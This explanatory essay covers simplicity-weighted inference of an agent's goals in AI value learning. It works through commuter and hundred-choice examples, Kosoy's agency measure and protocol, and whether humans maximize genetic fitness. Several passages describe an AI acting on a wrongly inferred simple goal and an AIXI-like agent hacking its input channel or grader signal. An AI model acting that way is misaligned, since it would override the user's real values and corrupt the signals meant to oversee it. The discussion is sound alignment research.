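# Simple but unintended goals in simplicity-weighted goal inference

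## Inferring a goal from simplicity and performance

Value learning is an approach to AI alignment in which an AI system infers what people want from what they do, so that programmers don't have to specify human values by hand. Its best-known branch, inverse reinforcement learning, searches for a reward function that would explain a record of behaviour. Most of these methods assume that people choose optimally, or would do so if not for random noise. But human mistakes are not random. People forget, plan too few steps ahead and repeatedly misjudge in the same direction, so an observer who treats every act as a competent attempt at the best outcome will infer the wrong goals.

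Some researchers have therefore looked for a rule for inferring the goal of an agent whose competence is unknown. One such rule balances how short a description of the goal can be with how well the agent's behaviour serves the goal compared with random behaviour. The rule attributes to the agent the goal with the best balance.

A rule that favours simple goals could infer that people aim to spread their genes, feel pleasure or win approval. Much of what people do serves these goals, and each is far shorter to state than what people care about on reflection. The same error could occur with a trained AI system, because the score used to train it may be simpler to specify than the behaviour its designers wanted.

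### A commuter's policy

Suppose that Marta goes to work each morning by tram, by bus, by bicycle or on foot. Before leaving she checks the weather and the tram service, and the news can come out in ten ways, from a dry day with everything running to ice and a strike. Her *policy* is the full rule for what she does after every possible history of observations. It covers histories that never occur: if ice and a strike never coincide in her lifetime, the policy still fixes what she would have done. (A realistic policy could depend on everything she has ever observed. Here only that morning's news counts.)

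A *utility function*, or goal, scores outcomes or histories. One candidate for Marta gives a point for every morning she takes the fastest way to work. The *description length* of a goal U, written K(U), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U in some fixed programming language. Switching languages changes every description length by at most a constant, although the constant can be large.

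Measuring how good she is at a goal requires two more things. The *environment distribution* is the range of possible worlds, with their weights, over which her performance is averaged. In this example, the ten kinds of morning are equally likely. The *baseline policies* are a distribution of random policies against which her performance is compared. Here, a baseline commuter picks one of the four means of transport at random for each kind of morning, which gives 4^10 = 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible policies.

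Marta takes the fastest way on eight of the ten kinds of morning. On the other two, she cycles even though the tram would be faster.

### Goals that fit any behaviour

If an observer looks only for a goal that Marta's behaviour serves as well as possible, the observer can always answer that her goal is to do exactly what she does. Vanessa Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, notes that anyone can construct such a utility function for any policy, and that the policy is then optimal under any beliefs about the world. This answer doesn't help an AI assist Marta, because it only restates her behaviour.

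*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) builds a general argument on cases like this. It divides a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which contains all her rationality and bias and turns the reward into a policy. An observer who knows the policy perfectly still has to work out which pair produced it. Any reward function fits, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy. Watching for longer cannot help, since the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

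When many explanations fit, the usual remedy is Occam's razor, which here means preferring the planner-reward pair with the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that this fails. A short program can turn any policy into a degenerate pair, such as a planner that ignores its reward with a reward of zero everywhere, or a planner that maximizes immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. Such pairs are nearly as short as the policy itself, and no pair can be much shorter than that. The pair that people would recognize as sensible has to contain much more information, including the size of every bias in every situation. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also leaves the behaviour unchanged and the length almost unchanged. The reversed pair implies that the person wants the opposite of what she seems to want and is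 systematically bad at getting it.

The claim that the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate pairs is a conjecture open to doubt. Perhaps the shortest program that generates a human policy works by first generating human values and biases. The degenerate pairs would then contain the sensible pair and be no shorter than it. But the sensible pair must also determine how far each act falls short of the best available one, and nobody has found a short way to compute that from the policy. The problem of reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture. It requires only a programming language in which a double negation adds little length. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which observation cannot supply.

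### The rule

A proposal that came out of the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme in 2022 states the inference rule in its plainest form. It adapts ideas of Kosoy's and leaves out much of her mathematics. The first quantity is the performance score:

g(U) = −log2 Pr[a baseline policy does at least as well on U as the agent does]

If half of all baseline policies match the agent, g is 1 bit; if one in a thousand does, g is about 10 bits. The probability that U is the agent's goal is then

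P(U) ∝ 2^(g(U) − K(U)).

The exponent, g − K(U), is the combined score, and a goal that scores one bit higher than another is twice as probable. In Bayesian terms, the factor 2^(−K(U)) is a prior that favours short goals, and the factor 2^g expresses a strong expectation that the agent is competent. That expectation serves as a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. The observer can no longer choose any planner that fits, and must credit the agent with skill in proportion to how rarely random behaviour would do as well.

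For Marta the counts below are exact, and the description lengths are invented for illustration.

| Goal | K(U), bits | Baseline policies that do at least as well | g(U), bits | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the fastest way to work | 7 | 436 | 11.2 | 4.2 |
| Take the fastest way, with her two exceptions written in | 19 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| Do exactly what Marta does | 23 | 1 | 20 | −3 |
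| Avoid the fastest way to work | 8 | 1,048,545 | 0.0 | −8.0 |
| Nothing matters | 2 | 1,048,576 | 0 | −2 |

Only one baseline policy in 2^20 does exactly what Marta does, so the contrived goal gets 20 bits for performance. But a program for that goal has to list her ten choices at two bits each, which cancels the 20 bits, and the few bits needed for the rest of the program push the total below zero. The reversed goal and the empty goal have short descriptions but get no bits for performance, because nearly every baseline policy does as well on them as she does.

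The expectation behind the proposal was that irrational behaviour would show up as a lower g rather than as a goal cluttered with exceptions. The example narrowly supports this. Adding the two slow mornings to the goal as exceptions raises g by 8.8 bits and lengthens the goal's description by about 8.7 bits, not counting the overhead of saying that exceptions exist at all. The two figures are close because, with a uniform baseline, scattered exceptions raise g by roughly as much as they lengthen the description. Exceptions that follow a pattern take fewer bits to describe, so adding them can raise g by more than it lengthens the description.

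The result also depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose Marta's brother takes the tram every day without looking at anything. His policy can be described in perhaps four bits, and the goal "always take the tram" might take six, yet he scores 20 bits on that goal against a baseline that picks at random. Subtracting the goal's six bits leaves 14, which would make a blind habit look far more purposeful than Marta's intelligent commuting. Weighting the baseline policies by simplicity as well fixes this, because a policy with a four-bit description then turns up about one time in sixteen. The brother's g drops to about 4, and his contrived goal falls below zero again. With such a baseline, no policy can score many more bits on its contrived goal than are needed to describe that goal.

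The 2022 proposal leaves the baseline and much else open. It expresses doubt that performance and simplicity should trade one for one, and suggests finding the rate by experimenting on simple agents with known goals. It also says that a realistic likelihood should rise with g and then fall, because humans are capable but not perfect.

### Kosoy's agency measure and her protocol

Kosoy came to the problem through her learning-theoretic agenda, which aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. She wants to be able to tell whether an arbitrary system is an agent, and of what kind, without presupposing its goal. An earlier intelligence measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter does not allow this, because it scores a policy by its expected reward over all computable environments, which requires choosing the reward beforehand. The result also depends heavily on the choice of programming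 language. Kosoy would use a better measure to learn human values by treating humans as agents, and to study how agents arise by accident, through evolution or inside a machine-learning system.

Kosoy's candidate is the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM. It assigns a single number to a policy, whereas the rule in the 2022 proposal gives a probability distribution over goals. Computing ADAM requires searching all pairs of computable utility functions and prior beliefs the agent might hold for the pair that the policy serves best, after a deduction for the pair's complexity. Kosoy informally interprets the number as how many of the bits needed to describe the policy contribute to its agency. The inferred goals are those that reach the maximum or come close to it. The goal of doing exactly what one does typically won't be among them, so she rejects the view, which she attributes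 to Armstrong and Mindermann, that a utility function can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

She does not claim that the answer is unique. A rock, she says, has no canonical utility function, and she expects the inferred goal to become stable only as agency grows without limit. Her first attempt to state this precisely was a conjecture that two utility functions with the same ideal policy must agree in a certain local sense. That conjecture was false, but she has since said that other versions may hold. Humans are far from the limit, so some ambiguity about their goals is to be expected even if the theory succeeds.

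The measure is part of a protocol by which an AI would infer its user's utility function and then maximize it. Kosoy first called the protocol PreDCA, for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. By 2023 it was called Physicalist Superimitation, and it is now called Computational Superimitation. A superimitator receives another agent's policy and pursues that agent's goals significantly better than the agent does.

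The protocol rests on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decision-making under uncertainty that a single probability distribution can't express. In the AXRP podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explained that an infra-Bayesian agent holds a set of probability distributions and maximizes its expected utility under the worst of them. The physicalist extension of the theory is meant to determine, for any hypothesis about the universe, which computations the universe is running. Agents are a kind of computation, so a measure such as ADAM can then identify which of those computations are agents.

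Under each hypothesis in its prior, the AI would list all the agents and look for the one that is its user. Kosoy suggests recognizing the user by causation, since a person sitting in front of the machine sees its outputs and affects its observations in a tighter loop than any other agent. If no agent fits, or several do, the AI discards the hypothesis. Otherwise it infers the user's utility function, using only the part of the user's life that precedes the AI's influence, which removes any incentive to change the user into someone easier to satisfy. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility across the remaining hypotheses. Because the theory represents the user as a program, the AI can in principle determine what the user would do in situations that never arose, which no record of past behaviour could provide.

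By Kosoy's description, all of this was informal in 2023, and work since then has gone mainly into foundations. One obstacle was a principle in the physicalist theory that running more computations can never make the world worse, which is an odd thing to require of human preferences. She now reports a seemingly satisfactory way around it, and a post on a version of the theory without the principle appeared in April 2025. Later posts that build on the agenda include lectures on statistical learning theory in October 2025 and a paper on sequence prediction in April 2026. Judging by their titles, these lay groundwork for the protocol rather than give a finished account of how it would infer a person's values.

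### A short goal that is wrong

A person's *reflective values* are what she would endorse wanting after careful, informed thought. This definition includes no method for working out what those values are. Reflective equilibrium is the best-known philosophical account of such a process, but Armstrong and Mindermann count it among proposals that remain underdefined and disputed. Still, most people can distinguish what they happen to do from what they would stand by.

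If asked, Marta says that the two slow mornings were no mistake, because she likes the ride and thinks it is good for her. She somewhat regrets taking the tram on a third kind of morning, when it is dry but the tram is quicker. On reflection, she wants to cycle when the weather allows and otherwise to take the fastest way. Suppose that this goal needs 14 bits. Her behaviour fits it on nine kinds of morning out of ten, and only 31 baseline policies do as well, so g is 15.0 and the combined score is 1.0. "Take the fastest way to work" still scores 4.2. The rule makes that simpler goal about nine times as probable as the one she would endorse, because the seven bits it saves in description outweigh the four it loses in performance. An AI that acted on the result would steer her onto the tram on every dry morning when the tram was quicker, and would treat her rides as mistakes.

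The description-length penalty cannot correct this error, because it is the reason the wrong goal scored higher. "Take the fastest way" is a natural goal that plenty of commuters have, and it predicts most of what Marta does without simply listing her actions. Over a whole life, genetic fitness, pleasure and approval would be the same kind of rival to a person's actual goals. Armstrong and Mindermann touch on genetic fitness when they discuss attempts to explain human biases as optimal for an ancestral environment. They object that such attempts assume human goals are roughly those of evolution, "which is certainly not the case".

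An AI could also pick the wrong agent. One concern in the 2022 proposal was that the search would turn up chess programs, thermometers or evolution, all of which may have simpler goals and higher scores than a human. Kosoy's causal test for the user addresses that danger, but it doesn't stop the AI from attributing the wrong goal to the right person.

The 2022 proposal describes two scenarios. In the first, humans are "imperfect but 'pretty good' maximizers of a utility function", and good priors together with an accurate model of the operator (the person whose values the AI is supposed to learn) narrow the candidates down to something close enough to what she wants. In the second, humans don't fit that description, and the procedure returns "a simple utility function with maxima that the operator wouldn't endorse". The authors suggest this might happen because human behaviour may score very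 low on the utility functions people would endorse. They thought the first scenario more likely and called the question an empirical one. The only trial they report used a toy agent with a very small set of possible goals, policies and environments.

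## When a shorter goal outscores the intended one

Let V be the intended goal, the one an observer ought to find, and let W be a shorter rival. The rule prefers W when g(W) − K(W) is larger than g(V) − K(V), where g is the performance score and K the description length. Rearranging gives the condition for a wrong attribution:

K(V) − K(W) > g(V) − g(W).

The left side is the number of bits W saves in description, and the right side is the number it loses in performance. Marta's case fits the formula because "take the fastest way to work" saved seven bits and lost about four. Examining more of an agent's behaviour changes the scores on the right but not the lengths on the left.

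### One hundred choices

In this invented example, an agent faces 100 yes-or-no choices. Each goal recommends an answer to each choice, and the utility is the number of answers that match the recommendations. Baseline policies answer by tossing a fair coin. The agent's answers match goal V's recommendations on 95 choices and goal W's on 80.

There are 2^100 baseline policies. A policy does at least as well on V as the agent if it misses at most five of V's recommendations, and 79,375,496 policies do. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 26.2, so g(V) is 100 − 26.2 = 73.8 bits. For W, a policy may miss up to 20 recommendations, and about 7 × 10^20 policies meet that limit, so g(W) is 30.7 bits. W therefore outscores V only if its description is more than 43 bits shorter, which is a small difference, since five characters of plain text at the usual 8 bits each take up 40 bits.

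With ten times as many choices and the same rates of fit, g(V) is about 718 bits and g(W) about 283, so the margin grows to 435 bits. Each additional choice adds roughly 0.44 bits. A rival that fits as well as W but is 80 bits shorter than V would win after 100 choices and lose after 200. As long as the agent keeps fitting V better than W and the baseline stays uniform, V wins after enough choices.

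### What both goals have in common

The whole 43-bit margin comes from the 15 additional choices that V fits. Each adds between two and four bits, because allowing one fewer miss leaves only between a quarter and a sixteenth of the qualifying policies.

Choices on which V and W recommend the same answer do much less to separate them. If the agent gets one more such choice right, g(V) rises by 0.93 bits and g(W) by 0.69, so V gains only 0.24 bits on W. If the agent sides with V on one more choice where the goals disagree, V gains 2.2 bits on W, about nine times as much.

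Some kinds of competence raise the scores for both goals equally, so the margin between them doesn't change. Suppose the agent must stay alive to make any of the 100 choices, only one baseline policy in a million keeps it alive, and dead agents score nothing on either goal. Both scores then rise by about 20 bits, and the margin is still 43 bits. Gaining resources has the same effect when both goals require the same resources. A person who eats, earns a living and stays out of the way of traffic will therefore score well on many goals. A high g for genetic fitness or pleasure would be weak evidence that she pursues it, unless her score on her own values were lower.

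### Environments that never separate the goals

If V and W recommend the same behaviour in every environment the observer considers, their performance scores are equal and the shorter goal is rated more probable. A goal that is ten bits shorter is about a thousand times as probable, and more observations from the same environments do not change that ratio.

A comment under *PreDCA*, an online summary of Kosoy's protocol, compares two goals involving human happiness. One is happiness as measured by certain chemical states in the brain. The other is the happiness people would want if they were much wiser, which excludes putting everyone's brain in a vat and making it feel happy. The first is plausibly shorter. The commenter expects an average human brain's policy to do about equally well on both. If so, the rule picks the first.

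Whether the two scores are equal depends on the environment distribution. If it includes worlds where people could enter the vat but would refuse, the two goals can be told apart. The observer can count these refusals even if nobody has yet had occasion to make them, because a policy also covers histories that never occur. But those worlds need enough weight to affect the average. The 2022 proposal left open which distribution to use. If the AI uses its current beliefs, it may have to test a hypothetical agent in a situation where that agent is about to die. If it weights worlds by simplicity instead, extremely simple and unrealistic worlds dominate the average. Such worlds are unlikely to contain friends, vats or most other things that distinguish a person's values from a crude substitute.

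The distribution can also greatly lower a rival goal's score. Suppose W rewards a high reading on a meter, and in some worlds the agent could jam the meter at its maximum but never does. Jamming it would raise the agent's average reading by more than all its ordinary work does. Every baseline policy that jams the meter, and otherwise performs no worse than chance, then beats the agent on W. If one baseline policy in a thousand meets both conditions, g(W) cannot exceed 10 bits, however skilfully the agent performs elsewhere.

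### Poor performance and rare events

More evidence helps V only if the agent serves V better than W. Suppose again that the agent fits V on 60 of the 100 choices and W on 80. Then g(V) is 5.1 bits, and W leads by 25.6 bits before the lengths are counted. Each further choice at these rates adds about 0.25 bits to W's lead. Because the rule assumes the agent is competent, an agent that wants V but regularly fails to act on it will look more and more like one that wants W.

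So far, utility has been a sum of separate contributions from each choice, but many things people care about don't work like that. Suppose that V depends on only three of the 100 choices and that the agent gets all three right. It serves V perfectly, but one in eight baseline policies does as well, so g(V) is 3 bits and the other 97 choices can't raise it. With 80 matches, g(W) is still 30.7 bits.

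All-or-nothing goals are even more sensitive to mistakes. If V counts matches and the agent gets 99 out of 100, g(V) is 93.3 bits. If V instead gives one point for a perfect record and nothing otherwise, the same answers earn zero. Every baseline policy does at least that well, so g(V) is also zero. A resolution never to betray a friend's secret has this form, so after a single lapse g(V) would provide no evidence of it.

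A general theory has to allow for goals of this kind. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, to a wider class of utility functions by assigning a utility to each possible history of interaction. One difficulty is that some of the agent's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history, so a utility function over whole histories must also assign a value to those that break off. Some researchers interpret the missing remainder as a chance of death.

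### How the baseline limits the evidence

The margin's growth with the number of choices depended on a uniform baseline, which has a serious flaw. The goal "do exactly what this agent does" gains one bit per choice, while V gains 0.71. If the agent's policy has a finite description, so does this goal, and after enough choices it will overtake V, just as V overtook W. Another comment under *PreDCA* makes essentially this point. Once there are more actions than bits in a description of the commenter's brain, the inferred goal would seem to be to act exactly like that brain.

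The reply in the thread is to weight baseline policies by simplicity, which also solved the problem of Marta's brother. But this weakens the argument from evidence. Where V's recommendations follow mechanically from the goal, the policy "work out what V recommends and do it" is hardly longer than V itself, and it fits V every time. A simplicity-weighted baseline will produce this policy with a probability of roughly 2^(−K(V)), so g(V) can't rise far above K(V). The same holds for W. Each combined score therefore has an upper limit, however many further choices are added, and a rival that fits less well may reach much the same limit as the intended goal.

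A limit on computing power could restore the difference. The rules of chess are short, and so is a program that finds the best move by searching every possible continuation, but no computer could finish the search. If the baseline contained only policies that could run in a reasonable time, a strong player would again score far more bits than it takes to state the object of the game. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy says that her agency measure inherits AIXI's problems, including its disregard for computing resources. She expects to eventually replace its complexity measure with one suited to agents with limited resources. Until then, the figure of 0.44 bits per choice applies to the uniform baseline, not to the rule in general.

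### Goals that refer to a signal

"Do whatever my doctor recommends" is a short instruction that can lead to very complicated behaviour. It doesn't need to include any medical knowledge, because the doctor already has it. Anyone following the instruction only has to identify the doctor and listen.

A *signal-defined goal* is specified in the same way, by reference to a mechanism in the world, such as "make this reward circuit output a high value" or "make this grader output a high value". The circuit may be a product of long evolution, and the grader may be a neural network with billions of parameters, but neither has to be written into the utility function. A utility function scores histories, and those histories already contain the mechanism and its outputs. The program for U only has to find the mechanism and read its output.

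AIXI is an extreme example of an agent with a signal-defined goal. The online post *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* gives a formula in which the agent maximizes a sum of rewards, and a fixed function extracts each reward from an observation. According to the post, such an agent would, given the chance, hack its input channel to observe only good things instead of trying to make good things happen. An observer who attributes a signal-defined goal to an agent is therefore also predicting what the agent would do with access to the mechanism that produces the signal.

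The length of these goals depends on how the histories represent the world. If every observation comes with a labelled reward, referring to the reward adds almost nothing to the program's length. If a history is a complete physical description of the world, the program has to specify one device and distinguish it from whatever it is connected to. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* raises a similar difficulty about observing people. If sensors on a user's muscles send signals to an AI, the AI might learn to refer to either the muscles or the sensors.

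The representation can also make the intended goal's description longer. Kosoy points out that AIXI's utility depends only on what it directly observes, whereas an agent might care about how many people suffer from malaria, whether or not it ever sees them. If histories contain only an agent's own observations, a program for that goal has to include a way to infer the number of cases from those observations, while a program for the reward signal does not. A richer representation would narrow this difference in length, and reflective values might have a short description that refers to the person who holds them.

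### The programming language and the weight on length

Changing the programming language can change a description length by roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. The difference K(V) − K(W) can change by as much as the combined length of two translators, one for each direction. These can easily be hundreds of bits long, while the margin in the example was 43 bits. A language with a built-in instruction for pleasure but none for friendship could make W win, and the reverse could make it lose. V's performance advantage eventually exceeds any such constant if it keeps growing, but if the goals perform equally well, the language alone may decide between them.

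There is no agreed way to choose the language. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call the choice of universal Turing machine, the mathematical counterpart of a programming language, a big open question. Switching machines changes description length by at most a constant, but they know of no comparable guarantee for AIXI, and they describe choices of machine that make it misbehave drastically. This matters for goal inference because an observer may use a language both to measure goals and to weight environments by simplicity. Kosoy claims only that the version of her measure meant for inferring goals is approximately invariant to the language that measures goals and policies, with the weighting of environments held fixed.

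The exchange rate between performance and length is also a choice. The 2022 proposal doubted that it should be one to one. If the combined score is g − λK, with some positive weight λ, then W wins when

λ(K(V) − K(W)) > g(V) − g(W).

In the 100-choice example, W has to be 86 bits shorter to outscore V when λ is one half, and about 22 bits shorter when λ is 2. If the two goals perform equally well and W is shorter, W outscores V at every positive λ. Setting λ to zero would remove the preference for short goals, but it would also allow the goal of doing exactly what one does back in.

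A likelihood that falls again at very high values of g, as in the same proposal, could also favour the wrong goal. An observer who expected a person to score about 30 bits on her true goal would find W's 30.7 more believable than V's 73.8, even if the two goals were equally long.

### A perfect agent

For an ideal agent, a goal's length may hardly matter. In Kosoy's measure, the performance term is the length of the shortest policy that does at least as well as the agent. For AIXI's own goal, this term is infinite because no program does as well as AIXI. A rival goal on which some program can match AIXI has a finite score, so it scores lower however short it is. The remaining danger is a different goal for which the same policy is also ideal.

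Kosoy's uniqueness conjecture, which proved false in its first form, was that essentially no unintended goal has the same ideal policy as the intended one. Under the conjecture, if a policy is ideal for two computable utility functions, then in the neighbourhood of any given history one function equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. This rescaling doesn't change what an agent should do.

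After a reader asked whether one could alter a utility function in places the best policy never reaches, Kosoy gave a counterexample in which the agent's utility function is changed to zero after some action the agent never takes. The policy is still optimal for the altered function, because the change only makes an avoided action less attractive, but the two functions differ by more than a rescaling. One possible fix was to consider only utility functions that depend on observations and not on actions. A reader found a counterexample to that too, although it involved an agent that always takes the same action and therefore has a finite score. The reader suspected that the problem would persist for agents with infinite scores but had no concrete example.

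The first counterexample does not determine the value of histories that the agent avoids. An AI more capable than the person it serves might bring about such histories. Kosoy considered requiring the two functions to agree only on histories that the policy can reach, but noted that this might not be enough for an AI meant to pursue someone's goals better than that person does.

Beliefs add another ambiguity. A man who stacks sandbags by his door may think a flood is likely, or may think it unlikely but dread it. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that an agent's beliefs and utility function can change together without changing its decision problem, so an observer who has to infer both should try to recover only their product. The rule in the 2022 proposal avoids this ambiguity by fixing the environment distribution in advance, but this risks mistaking an unusual belief for an unusual desire.

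Kosoy expects the ambiguity to disappear in the limit of unbounded agency, but an agent at that limit is already optimal and doesn't need help. For an agent below the limit, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out whatever the AI gains by pursuing that goal more effectively. Her preferred solution is to give the AI better computing hardware than the original agent has, so that it could improve even on someone who makes excellent use of a limited mind.

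## Humans as maximizers of genetic fitness

A woman who spends several years helping to raise her sister's children may have fewer of her own and still leave more copies of her genes than if she had never helped. *Inclusive fitness* allows for this. It is an individual's effect on the spread of its genes, through its own offspring and through relatives weighted by relatedness. The biologist William Hamilton introduced it in 1964, together with a condition for when natural selection favours helping a relative:

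rb > c.

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the relative raises, and r is their relatedness, roughly the chance that they share a given gene through a recent common ancestor. Relatedness is 1/2 for full sisters and 1/8 for first cousins. If the woman has one fewer child because she helps her sister, and her sister raises three more, rb is 1.5, which is greater than c, so selection favours the help. For a cousin, rb would be only 3/8, and selection would work against helping.

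Desmond and Huneman's *The Ontology of Organismic Agency* describes inclusive fitness as a count that includes relatives' offspring, scaled by relatedness, so even a sterile individual can have high inclusive fitness. Hamilton's stricter definition includes only the extra offspring that result from the individual's own behaviour, so ten nieces whom an uncle has never met add nothing to his inclusive fitness.

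### Why fitness is a serious candidate

Stags lock antlers to gain access to mates. Tiny aquatic animals called bryozoans grow defensive spines when they detect chemicals from the sea slugs that prey on them. Behaviour like this makes sense if the organism is trying to spread its genes. Behavioural ecologists use this idea when they analyse an animal's behaviour as if the animal were maximizing its inclusive fitness, an approach Alan Grafen called the maximizing agent analogy. According to Desmond and Huneman, many behavioural ecologists regard this as shorthand for an explanation in terms of selection and do not believe that the animal literally has such a goal.

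According to Wilson's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, the philosopher Samir Okasha considers the analogy justified only if an organism has "unity of purpose". This means that its traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, the organism's fitness. If humans meet that condition, an observer using the inference rule should expect a single short goal to explain a lot of complicated behaviour.

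Some evidence from earlier societies supports the same conclusion. Richer men tended to have more children in many pre-industrial populations, and in some traditional societies family sizes come close to what would maximize long-term fitness. Small families are also compatible with maximizing fitness. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, used church registers to follow three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and found evidence that women faced a trade-off between having many children and having children who survived and reproduced.

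The argument has to rest on observations like these because theory alone doesn't support it. Okasha concluded that theory doesn't justify the general claim that natural selection maximizes fitness. Martens (2019), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Measure of Biological Utility*, questions whether inclusive fitness is the right quantity for the analogy. The method's success with antlers and spines therefore doesn't guarantee that it will work for people who use contraception.

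### Writing fitness as a program

The description length of "spread your genes" depends on the program that computes the goal from a history of the world, not on the three-word phrase. Writing out a human genome of about three billion letters, at two bits each, would take about six billion bits. The program can instead point to the person's body and refer to whatever genes it contains, much as a signal-defined goal refers to a grader.

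The program also needs a rule for counting copies. Cells from the tumour that killed Henrietta Lacks in 1951 have multiplied in laboratories ever since, and a program that counted DNA molecules would rank her among the most successful people in history. To exclude these cells, the program needs a definition of an organism. Any two people have nearly identical DNA, so the program has to trace descent instead of looking for matching sequences. Because Hamilton's measure depends on what an individual's behaviour caused, the program must compare the actual history with one in which the individual gave no help. It must also specify how many generations to wait before counting copies.

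Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, solved a simpler version of this problem when they estimated the fitness of people in a Swedish birth cohort. For each living descendant, they estimated the number of future children from the descendant's age, sex and existing children. They multiplied the result by the descendant's relatedness to the original cohort member, which is 0.5 for a child, 0.25 for a grandchild and 0.125 for a great-grandchild, and then added everything up. A utility function that scores complete histories wouldn't need these forecasts, because the histories would include the later births. But it would have to cover siblings, cousins and the effects of helping them to measure inclusive fitness, and the Swedish measure left these out.

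Simpler goals track fitness closely. In the Swedish data, estimated fitness had a correlation of 0.84 with the number of children and 0.97 with the number of grandchildren. A program that counts grandchildren doesn't need a causal comparison or a table of relatedness, so the rule might rank "have many grandchildren" above inclusive fitness.

Nobody has measured these description lengths. Friendship and justice would also be hard to define in physical terms, and a person's values include many such concepts, so fitness still plausibly has a much shorter description. If so, whether the rule infers that people have fitness as their goal depends mainly on how well their behaviour promotes it.

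### Prosperity and small families

*Social versus reproductive success* (Vining, 1986) reviewed the evidence for modern urban societies and found that people with more wealth, more success and higher measured aptitudes generally had fewer children. If people used their resources to spread their genes, those with more resources should have more descendants. The exception was people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when fertility was rising. Sociobiologists most often cited this group as support for their theory.

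Fertility has fallen far since then. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives a global rate of 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. This measure, the total fertility rate, is the number of children a woman would have if current birth rates at each age applied throughout her life, so it can temporarily understate family size when people postpone having children. MUFG's *Startling Math of TFR* (2026) lists the UN's 2026 estimates for the world's 20 largest economies. Only Saudi Arabia, at 2.27, is above the 2.1 births per woman that usually keep a population stable. The United States is at 1.62, China at 1.03 and South Korea at 0.76. The Pew Research Center puts Africa's rate at about 4.0.

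Global fertility may already be below replacement. In a 2026 paper described in Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that global fertility is at most 2.19, while the replacement rate is about 2.20. They acknowledge that the difference is within measurement error.

Having a small family might still spread more genes in the long term. Parents with one or two children can spend more on each, and if wealth passes down the generations, those children might eventually produce more descendants. Goodman and colleagues tested this with records of 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929. They linked these people to their parents and to all their registered descendants up to the end of 2009.

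Small families did bring social advantages. Children from families with one or two children got school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families with seven or more. They were also more likely to go to university and had higher incomes. These advantages persisted among grandchildren and great-grandchildren, though they weakened with each generation. But the later descendants of small families were no more likely to survive or marry, and they didn't have more children.

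Members of the cohort had 1.7 children on average. Their estimated fitness rose in nearly a straight line with the number of children they had, even in the largest families, so the best number for fitness was far above the number people actually had. The study is observational and covers a single cohort from one part of Sweden, and its fitness estimates depend on the birth and death rates of 2009 continuing. Still, it is strong evidence against the idea that these people kept their families small to have more descendants later.

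The cohort's history also fits Vining's exception. Its members had many of their children between 1935 and 1960, and those with higher-status parents, especially the men, had more children. In the next generation, the family's former status made no difference to how many children people had.

Even a mother of one does far better at fitness than almost all baseline policies, so these figures don't imply that modern people have low performance scores for it. But much of her score comes from staying alive, which counts equally towards most other goals. Decisions about family size are more informative, because people often have to choose between more descendants and things such as education, income or free time. Faced with this choice, many people choose to have fewer descendants.

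### Childless by choice

Suppose Elena chooses to have no children and gives her relatives no help. Her inclusive fitness is zero. Nearly every baseline policy does at least as well, including those that would kill her within a week. Only policies that reduce her relatives' chances of having children do worse. If one baseline policy in a thousand does that, g is −log2(0.999), or about 0.001 bits. Even the empty goal "nothing matters" would have a higher combined score than fitness, because its performance score is about the same and its description is shorter.

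This is the right result for Elena, but the method is unreliable because a score based on one actual life measures luck as well as purpose. An infertile couple who spend ten years trying to have a child also get a score of about zero if an observer counts only what happened. A man who fathers a child by accident and helps to keep it alive gets a high score, because few baseline policies would do so well.

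The rule deals with luck by averaging performance over many possible worlds. In some, the couple's treatment works, and in others the man's accident doesn't happen. For Elena, the result depends on how much weight the observer gives to worlds like those humans evolved in. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that in such worlds, without reliable contraception, her policy would lead to two surviving children, and that one baseline policy in 2^40 does as well. Suppose also that one baseline policy in 2^30 raises two children in the modern world.

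| Worlds included | Elena's average score | g for fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Modern only | 0 | about 0 bits |
| Half modern, half ancestral | 1 | at most 30 bits |
| Ancestral only | 2 | 40 bits |

With the mixture, g can't exceed 30 bits, because a baseline policy can match Elena's average by raising two children in the modern world and none in the ancestral one.

To calculate Elena's performance in ancestral worlds, the observer has to decide when her policy begins. If it begins in adulthood, she arrives on the savannah with her memories and her wish to remain childless. She would try to avoid pregnancy there too, which would lower her fitness score. If it begins at birth, a baby with her brain grows up among foragers and becomes a different woman, who may never form that wish. The average then describes what a newborn could have become, so a goal inferred from it might not be the adult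 Elena's.

Without contraception, people who enjoy sex and care for their children behave much like people trying to spread their genes, so simplicity-weighted inference would choose between these goals largely by description length.

Averaging over ancestral worlds alone therefore favours fitness, because it leaves out the situations in which what people want differs from what would increase their fitness. An AI meant to help Elena has to act in the modern world, so modern worlds should carry substantial weight. In those worlds, a man could father dozens of children through sperm banks, as a fitness maximizer would, yet few men try. Baseline policies that keep a man alive and send him to a sperm bank would achieve higher fitness than a father of two, which limits how high the father's g for fitness can be.

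### Executing adaptations

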